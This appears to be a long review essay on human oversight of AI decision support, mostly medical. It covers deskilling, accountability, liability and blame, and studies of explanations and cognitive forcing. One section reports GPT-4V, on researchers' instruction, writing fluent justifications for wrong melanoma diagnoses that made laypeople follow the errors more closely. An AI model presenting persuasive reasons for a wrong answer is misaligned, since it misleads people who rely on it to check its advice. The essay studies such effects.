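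*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that medical schools and hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. This would protect the practice that beginners need most. But research on teaching, as described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, suggests that guidance helps people who do not yet understand a subject and can get in the way once they do. A complete ban could withhold help from the people who benefit from it most. Giving beginners questions and corrections, but not finished answers, would fit both the proposal and the research. No trial has yet compared these arrangements over the full length of medical training.

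Experienced people can also fail to gain skills in areas that are new to them. A senior doctor who encounters a rare disease is a beginner with that disease, and can fail to learn about it in the same way a student can.

### Do the lost skills still matter?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a decline in skill is not always harmful. They call it skill reallocation when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths are dangerous. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. Lenharo gives the example of satellite navigation, which has weakened people's ability to find their own way, though few drivers want to give it up.

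This is a reasonable view of some skills, but it needs evidence that people use the freed attention well. The Polish study can't provide this evidence because the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves say that reallocating attention becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

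How much absence matters depends on how common it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is right, and that AI also lowers detection by 6 points whenever it is off. If it is off in one examination in ten, the average effect is still a gain:

(0.9 × 8.1) − (0.1 × 6.0) = 6.7 points

The losses would outweigh the gains only if the AI were off in more than about 57% of examinations. So rare breakdowns are a weak reason not to use a good system, at least when each one affects only a few patients. But as Budzyń and colleagues point out, the 8.1-point gain in those trials overstates the benefit if the doctors had already become worse at working without AI.

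People know they need the skill when the system is unavailable, but not when it is running and wrong. In another of the December letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to serrated polyps, growths that can also lead to cancer. AI has not helped doctors find these the way it has helped them find adenomas, so a doctor who waits for the software to mark something, instead of searching, could miss more of them even though the AI is working as designed.

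Loss of skill can also turn a useful check into a harmful one. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor who reviews its answers wrongly changes three of those 90. If the doctor also catches five of the ten errors, the final answer is right in 92 cases, which is better than the AI alone. If the doctor's skill declines and they catch only two errors, the final answer is right in only 89 cases, which is worse than the AI alone.

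Checking an answer does not always require the ability to produce it. Someone with a calculator can notice an absurd total without being able to do long division, if they know roughly how large the answer should be. The skill to preserve for each task is therefore whatever lets a person recognise a wrong answer. Some skills are also worth learning because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue this about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need in order to understand algebra.

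Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that the skill needed to check an AI's work may be among those that suffer most. The engineers who had used the AI did particularly badly on quiz questions about diagnosing errors in code, which they would have to do to find a mistake in AI-written code.

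## Does being responsible make people more careful?

Being able to find an AI's mistakes only helps if people look for them. Many organisations expect people to look if they are responsible for the decision, because they then have a reason to check the advice behind it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher quoted by PsyPost, describes the standard reassurance about AI as "don't worry, a human will check its work".

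This reassurance assumes that people who are formally responsible also feel responsible, and that more effort would let them catch the error. It also assumes that whoever judges them afterwards will reward a sound decision, even one that went against the AI.

### Accountable for what?

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability makes people more careful when they use a fallible automated aid in a simulated cockpit. Participants who expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce these errors. A likely reason is that checking a gauge improves accuracy but takes time. Similarly, radiologists have a reason to check the AI if their hospital holds them accountable for mistakes, but not if it only holds them accountable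 for how many scans they read per hour.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presents this result as a remedy for automation bias, and contrasts it with knowledge of AI, which does not reliably help. In a healthcare study it cites, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than either novices or experts did.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots may already feel so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students.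 But the feeling may not cause the checking, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

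### Raising the stakes

No one seems to have published a close replication of the 2000 experiment with a modern AI system. Several newer experiments use money instead, on the theory that people who lose money for mistakes will take more care.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time. Workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer and, on some reviews, lost 80 cents for a wrong one.

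The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also did not reliably get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Extra care probably helped little because people who judge fake reviews on their own do barely better than guessing. When the researchers instead paid only for correct answers given within 30 seconds, people rushed, taking about 20 seconds, and their accuracy fell. Responsible people in hospitals and courts often work under both kinds of pressure.

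Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 participants reasoning problems that people can solve if they think carefully. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, except on one problem that everyone worked on alone. About half earned money for correct answers and found out after each problem whether they had been right.

| Share of problems solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
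|---|---|---|
| No assistant available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback clearly helped people reject wrong advice. Among those who consulted the assistant when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. But people also became much better at solving problems alone, so the harm from wrong advice did not shrink. They scored about 12 percentage points lower with a wrong assistant than alone when they had no pay or feedback, and about 19 points lower when they had both. This comparison is rough because the figures for working alone come from one problem per person. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, and few professionals learn within seconds whether they were right, as these participants did.

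A responsible person can also decline to decide and ask for another test or a second opinion. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could answer "I don't know" at any time. The researchers chose these questions because the AI almost always got them wrong.

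In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Of these participants, those without AI declined to answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% for those with AI. The stakes made people with AI consult it on fewer questions (4.5 of six instead of 5.3) and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People with the same stakes but no AI got 27% right. Those with both stakes and AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, although answering "I don't know" would have cost them nothing.

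These participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so they were not foolish to trust it. Their confidence may explain why the stakes had so little effect, since a penalty gives people less reason to check an answer they feel sure of than one they doubt. In another of the experiments, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it.

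### Responsibility for checking at work

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) examines a task closer to ordinary office work. Across six experiments, 1,370 people imagined jobs in which they approved text written by AI. In one experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop, two of which contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop never closed. The researchers told some participants to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

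Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of AI complacency, their term for neglecting to check, but their evidence does not establish this. They randomly assigned people to high or low accountability, but their main analysis used how accountable people said they felt, which also depends on personality. That analysis links felt accountability to self-reported complacency, and complacency to accepting incorrect posts. They do not report how many people in each group approved the mistakes, which would be the simplest comparison. They also cite Haduong and Smith as evidence that higher stakes improve accuracy, but that experiment did not find this.

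In Le and Kunz's last experiment, participants handled a warranty claim and expected to be judged either on the result or on whether they had followed company procedure. Complacent people were more likely than others to accept the AI's error when they expected to be judged on procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on the result. Le and Kunz suggest that completing the required steps can feel like checking. If so, a form on which an official confirms having reviewed the AI's output could give false reassurance.

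Simply reminding people of their responsibility may do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did.

Professionals doing their own jobs seem to resist wrong advice better than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive causes much of the bias seen in experiments. But the experts also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of responsibility from that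 of knowledge.

Even professionals who make the final decision miss errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which the teachers could revise. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Gaube and colleagues had found no significant effect of the label among physicians, so this is some of the first evidence that professionals correct certain errors less fully when they think an AI made them.

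### Does the support weaken the sense of responsibility?

If people check because they feel responsible, a system that makes them feel less responsible could also make them check less. Cummings raised this concern about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, well before current AI.

People assign less responsibility to a person when an AI does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision in which the AI had a small, moderate or large role. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7. The AI's rose by more, from 1.99 to 4.76. The study's design partly produced this result, because the scenarios also described how much authority the human had. In an experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and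 colleagues found that explanations of an AI's advice can shift responsibility towards the AI and encourage over-reliance.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised an autonomous delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone got into trouble and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a response. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all.

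In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People who could select only one action felt much less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues report test statistics and charts instead of average ratings, but their main statistic implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings. People with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible.

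Faas and colleagues present this as a dilemma. Restricting what overseers can do may prevent accidents, but one reason for having an overseer is to make a person genuinely responsible, and a person with no real choice isn't responsible. They see some hope in the finding that two options preserved the feeling of responsibility as well as six did, because designers could perhaps remove the dangerous options and still leave a meaningful choice.

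The accuracy results make that compromise less attractive. In this experiment, only the group with one option made significantly better decisions. Cutting the options from six to two brought no clear gain in safety. With only one option, the human contributes little, and Faas and colleagues ask whether such a system should require an overseer at all.

Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet people who had several useless options felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. By giving staff the appearance of choice, a company could therefore make them feel responsible for failures they had no power to stop.

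### Blame for failures nobody at the controls could prevent

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the human closest to an automated system can similarly protect the system and the organisation behind it when the system fails, by absorbing blame that would otherwise reach them. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had led the operators to believe that an open valve was closed.

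The argument applies easily to decision support. A hospital buys a model, sets the cut-off for its alerts and decides how many patients each doctor must see. If the model is wrong and a tired doctor accepts its advice, only that doctor's signature is on the record. Blaming the doctor may seem to settle the matter, even though the model and the workload stay the same.

The main reply is that someone must answer to the people who were harmed. A patient injured by a wrong diagnosis needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, and software can provide neither. If professionals could blame the AI, and developers could blame the professional who had the final say, the patient might get nothing. A doctor who ignored clear evidence on the screen also deserves some blame, even if the AI's advice was bad.

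Both positions can be right, because answering for a decision is different from deserving all the blame for it. Faas and colleagues write that philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for a harm only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. A doctor who had the time and information to notice the error can meet both conditions. A doctor who had neither may still owe the patient an honest account, but more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the work.

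### What jurors punish

Courts may judge professionals differently. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had harmed a patient by missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had detected, compared with about 50% when the AI missed it too and 56% when there was no AI. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79%, 64% and 65%. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore made the radiologist more likely to lose, while making the same mistake as the AI gave no clear protection compared with having no AI.

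This gives radiologists a reason to accept AI warnings they doubt. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and four of those patients have a disease. If the radiologist follows every flag, 96 people have unnecessary tests, but few of them will sue. If the radiologist rejects every flag, the four patients with the disease can point to a recorded warning. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts, and any woman whose alert was rejected and who later developed cancer could point to that alert.

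Fear of a lawsuit would therefore discourage careful judgement when the AI raises a false alarm. It would not encourage radiologists to stop searching when the AI finds nothing, because the mock jurors did not clearly excuse radiologists for missing something the AI had also missed. But these jurors read a short description on their own, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

Judges who use risk scores might face similar pressure. If a judge releases someone against a score's recommendation and that person commits a crime, the judge might be blamed more than if the score had recommended release. In two survey experiments, reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did not find that the public generally assigns blame this way. Judges could still follow scores out of fear of blame, since they don't know how the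 public would react.

### The school in Minab

Responsibility can be hard to assign, as a strike on a school in Iran shows. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

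Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26.

The pace alone does not prove that people failed to check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Who is responsible also depends on which of the reported causes is correct. If the intelligence was out of date, those who maintained it may bear more responsibility than the officer who approved the strike. If someone ignored a warning, it matters who received it and whether they had the authority to stop the attack.

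## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Explanations might help people check an AI's advice. A doctor can do little to check a bare answer such as "melanoma", but if the software gives the mole's irregular border as its reason, the doctor can look at the border. If people use explanations this way, they should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

A language model can write equally fluent reasons for a right answer and a wrong one. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, point out that people tend to hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, which gives listeners a clue. A model's explanation may contain no such clue. That could be one reason explanations made no clear difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

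### Laypeople and physicians judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments. Nature Medicine published the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first part, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They answered with and without an AI that was right about ten images and wrong about two.

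Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how laypeople's accuracy changed compared with working alone.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
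| Answer and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives these figures, 13.4 and 21.1, as percentages, but they are percentage points. (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) is about 7.7, which is the overall gain in percentage points that Xu and colleagues report for written explanations.

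Most of the harm came from the wrong answer itself, which led to a loss of 14.6 points even without an explanation. A written explanation added 6.5 points to that loss, and 4.8 points to the gain when the AI was right. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but the two together show that written explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. Laypeople followed the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong, so the explanations persuaded them without helping them check its advice.

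The way the researchers produced the explanations helps to show why. A separate model made each diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis and instructed it to explain the reason for the diagnosis. GPT-4V justified the diagnosis even when it was wrong. For example, it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by stating that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", although harmless moles can also be lopsided. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent, but often relied on ambiguous ones. They add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

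In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in an image, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points. Its answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed.

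In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu, who argues that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a layperson may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers for wrong AI advice to change. A physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and named a different wrong disease would also get the same score as one who copied the AI.

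The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who seemed to defer to the AI more than physicians did. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this definition includes anyone who didn't know the diseases that the AI got wrong, so part of the difference may come from what the two groups knew rather than how easily they were persuaded.

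Written explanations may also have helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be wrong. Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had these explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order another test for those patients.

### How often must the advice be right?

Explanations that make people follow all advice more closely can still improve accuracy on average if the advice is usually right. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by *g* points when the advice is right and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is wrong. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change is:

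*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

This is positive only when *a* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), the break-even point.

The figures from Khanna and colleagues suit this calculation because they isolate the effect of the explanation. In a preregistered experiment, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital answered 15 questions, taken from an examination bank, about which drug to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. They earned more for more accurate answers. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the model's reasons as well as its recommendation.

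Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

| Comparison | *g* | *l* | Break-even | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: answer and written explanation, against no AI | 13.4 | 21.1 | 61% | 83% |
| Laypeople: answer and written explanation, against answer only | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% | 83% |
| Medical students: advice and explanation, against advice only | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% | 73% |

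Explanations passed the test in both experiments, raising average accuracy by about 3.3 points for the students and 2.9 for the laypeople, although the laypeople's gain could be due to chance. The first row is relevant to a different question, whether to give people the AI at all.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but in skin cancer diagnosis they are not. AI help raised laypeople's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which could be chance. It therefore reduced false alarms without clearly helping people find more cancers. If each right answer lost to a wrong explanation did five times as much harm as each right answer gained did good, the break-even point in the second row would rise from 58% to 87%, and the explanations would fail the test.

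Passing the test also doesn't mean that people can tell good advice from bad. In both experiments *l* was positive, which means wrong advice did more harm with an explanation than without one. If explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, wrong advice would have done less harm with them.

Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve this problem for the students. Some saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered their performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

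### Does expertise protect people?

The student experiment also suggests that knowledge doesn't always protect people from persuasive errors. Students who were more competent but appropriately unsure gained only 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. For them to break even, the model had to be right about 78% of the time. It was right 73% of the time, so explanations slightly lowered their average accuracy. Less competent students who were overconfident gained 9.9 points and lost about 2.5, so their break-even point was about 20%.

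This may differ from the physicians' results because the competent students had more correct answers to be talked out of, whereas the physicians rarely had a correct diagnosis to begin with. The students were also still learning, and those who were unsure may have been especially open to a good argument. However, these are subgroups of a fairly small sample, and the figures could be different in another one.

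Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to less competent users, or only when the AI is very confident. They calculated that either policy would work better than always showing explanations, but they did not test either one on new participants. The second policy would also fail whenever the AI was very confident but wrong.

### Radiologists and the format of an explanation

Practising specialists should be better able to use an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others were shown output from GPT-4, which was either a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step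 reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points better than those who saw the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists judge whether the model was right.

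The data only partly support this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and one more correct answer in 20 cases could account for up to 5 of those 7.2 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. However, radiologists with any form of AI help got at least 89% of those cases right, which left little room for a difference.

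The last column of the table shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer, so the reasoning did not clearly help them catch errors. Faults in the reasoning also made little difference when the diagnosis was right. Radiologists followed it 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% when it was not. They may have recognised on their own that these diagnoses were right, but there is no sign in these figures that they used the explanation to check the diagnosis.

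The list of five did worst, even though doctors routinely compare possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

A group at the German Cancer Research Center tried to build explanations that dermatologists could inspect. Its system names the visual features they use to recognise melanoma and marks where those features appear in the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with seeing the AI's answer alone.

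The group's next study found a small improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's answer, and then the same images with explanations as well. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

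The researchers think the later system may have done better because it was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one showed all of them. But the explanations always came second, so seeing the same images again could also have produced the gain. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but a second attempt could help even doctors who don't remember the first.

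Eye-tracking showed that when dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes settled on more points in the image, about five more if they saw only its answer and about six more if they also saw its explanation. Disagreement seems to have prompted extra checking with or without an explanation.

Published studies as a whole look more favourable. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, and 23 reported a positive effect. But explanations can have a positive effect on average and still make wrong advice more harmful, as the experiment with medical students shows. Only six studies in the review measured safety. Two found a positive effect, two found a negative effect, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

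### Reasons a person can check

An explanation is most useful for catching errors when it makes a claim about the case that could turn out to be false, and when the person can find out whether it is. Common kinds of explanation differ greatly in this respect:

- A heat map shows where a model's attention fell, but not what it detected there. Chanda and colleagues warn that a doctor who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume the model used it, when the model may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark. Heat maps also gave clinicians no clear protection from the biased model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.
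- Similar images invite comparison, but in the skin-image study the software chose only images that shared its own diagnosis. They would therefore appear to support a wrong answer as well as a right one.
- A named feature at a marked place is easier to test. A dermatologist can look there and see whether the feature is present, although a layperson may not recognise it.

Written reasons can mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are not. In one of the prescription questions, GPT-4o favoured a cholesterol drug for a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack. It cited his cholesterol and triglyceride levels, which any student could find in the question. But the choice also depended on a rule that cholesterol should take priority for such a patient, which students had to know already because nothing in his record could confirm it.

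An explanation can help with this kind of checking even if it does not reveal how the system reached its answer. GPT-4V had no information about how the other model had reached its diagnosis of melanoma, but an irregular border is evidence of melanoma whichever model identifies it. Knowing the system's actual reasons matters more for predicting where it will fail, for example because it relies on pen marks.

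The best evidence that checking works comes from the earlier dermatology experiment, in which physicians nearly always kept their own correct answer when they found that no source supported the assistant's wrong one. None of these experiments compared checkable and uncheckable reasons for the same advice, so the importance of checkable reasons is still an inference. It would explain why merely adding an explanation has mixed effects, because reasons that people can't check make both right and wrong advice more persuasive.

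Even accurate reasons can mislead if they are one-sided. The mole may really have been lopsided, and a person who confirmed this would have become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a clinician disagrees with the AI, the system could also show features that conflict with its answer, but they did not test this.

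## Do warnings, delays and a first opinion of one's own help?

Besides adding explanations, designers can ask people for their own answer first, make them wait before accepting the advice, or warn them that the system makes mistakes. These designs can slow decisions down and lead people to reject good advice along with bad, so a design that reduces over-reliance may not improve decisions on average.

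### Judging before the advice arrives

Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of timing with a simulation of the two-button screen that Catalan prison officials use. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability that each was guilty as low, medium or high. About half saw a supposed AI's rating and confirmed or modified it before giving their own judgement, and the others did so afterwards. The AI was right about the first two defendants, but its rating of the third contradicted the statements.

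| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement right on both defendants when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Right after confirming or modifying the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% (difference could be chance) |

Among people who judged first, 66.2% were right before they saw the wrong rating, compared with 36.8% of people who saw the rating first. This gap shows how much harm the wrong rating did. It does not show that judging first protects the final decision, because once the people who judged first saw the rating, the share who were right fell to 43.2%, which is not clearly better than 36.8%.

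Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right one. By subtraction, the other 67 chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the statements and the AI. Counting only how often people accepted wrong advice would miss the AI's apparent influence on these 67.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine defendants, and the AI was wrong about three of the defendants. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI's rating to guilt, people who judged before seeing the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. But the final ratings of those who judged first were again no better. In that group, 31.3% were right about all three defendants the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

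When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference in this larger experiment, so people who judge first may not lose much good advice. But a first judgement seems to offer little protection if people don't keep it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and asking another person or a committee to examine disagreements. That would preserve the first judgement, but someone else would have to spend time on each disagreement.

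### Making people think first

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can see or accept the advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to guard against hasty conclusions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied it to AI advice.

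They analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
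- They gave an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Yet accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The likely reason is that people also rejected more good advice. Because the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the table implies these accuracies for the meals it got right:

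- Immediate advice: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
- Cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. With those effects, it raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases (5 ÷ (19 + 5)). If the AI were right 90% of the time, forcing would lower average accuracy by about 2.6 points. These estimates are rough because the five-point loss could be partly chance and people might react differently to a better system. Forcing could still be worthwhile with an accurate system if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

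How much time a delay adds depends on the work. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent about 30 seconds on a mammogram that had no tag or alert, so a 30-second wait would double that time if they sat idle. It would add much less if they used the wait to examine the image, which is the purpose of the delay.

Staff may not welcome any of these designs. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports Buçinca's view that people disliked them. In the experiment's ratings, however, only people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, clearly preferred immediate advice. These people also benefited most consistently from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with high and low need for cognition find the right ingredient, but only those with a high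 need clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed most markedly among people with a low need for cognition.

### When a trusted system gets worse

Buçinca's simulated AI was wrong at a steady rate, but a real system can deteriorate after people have learned to trust it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, describes a randomised trial of this situation. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced in steps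 from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

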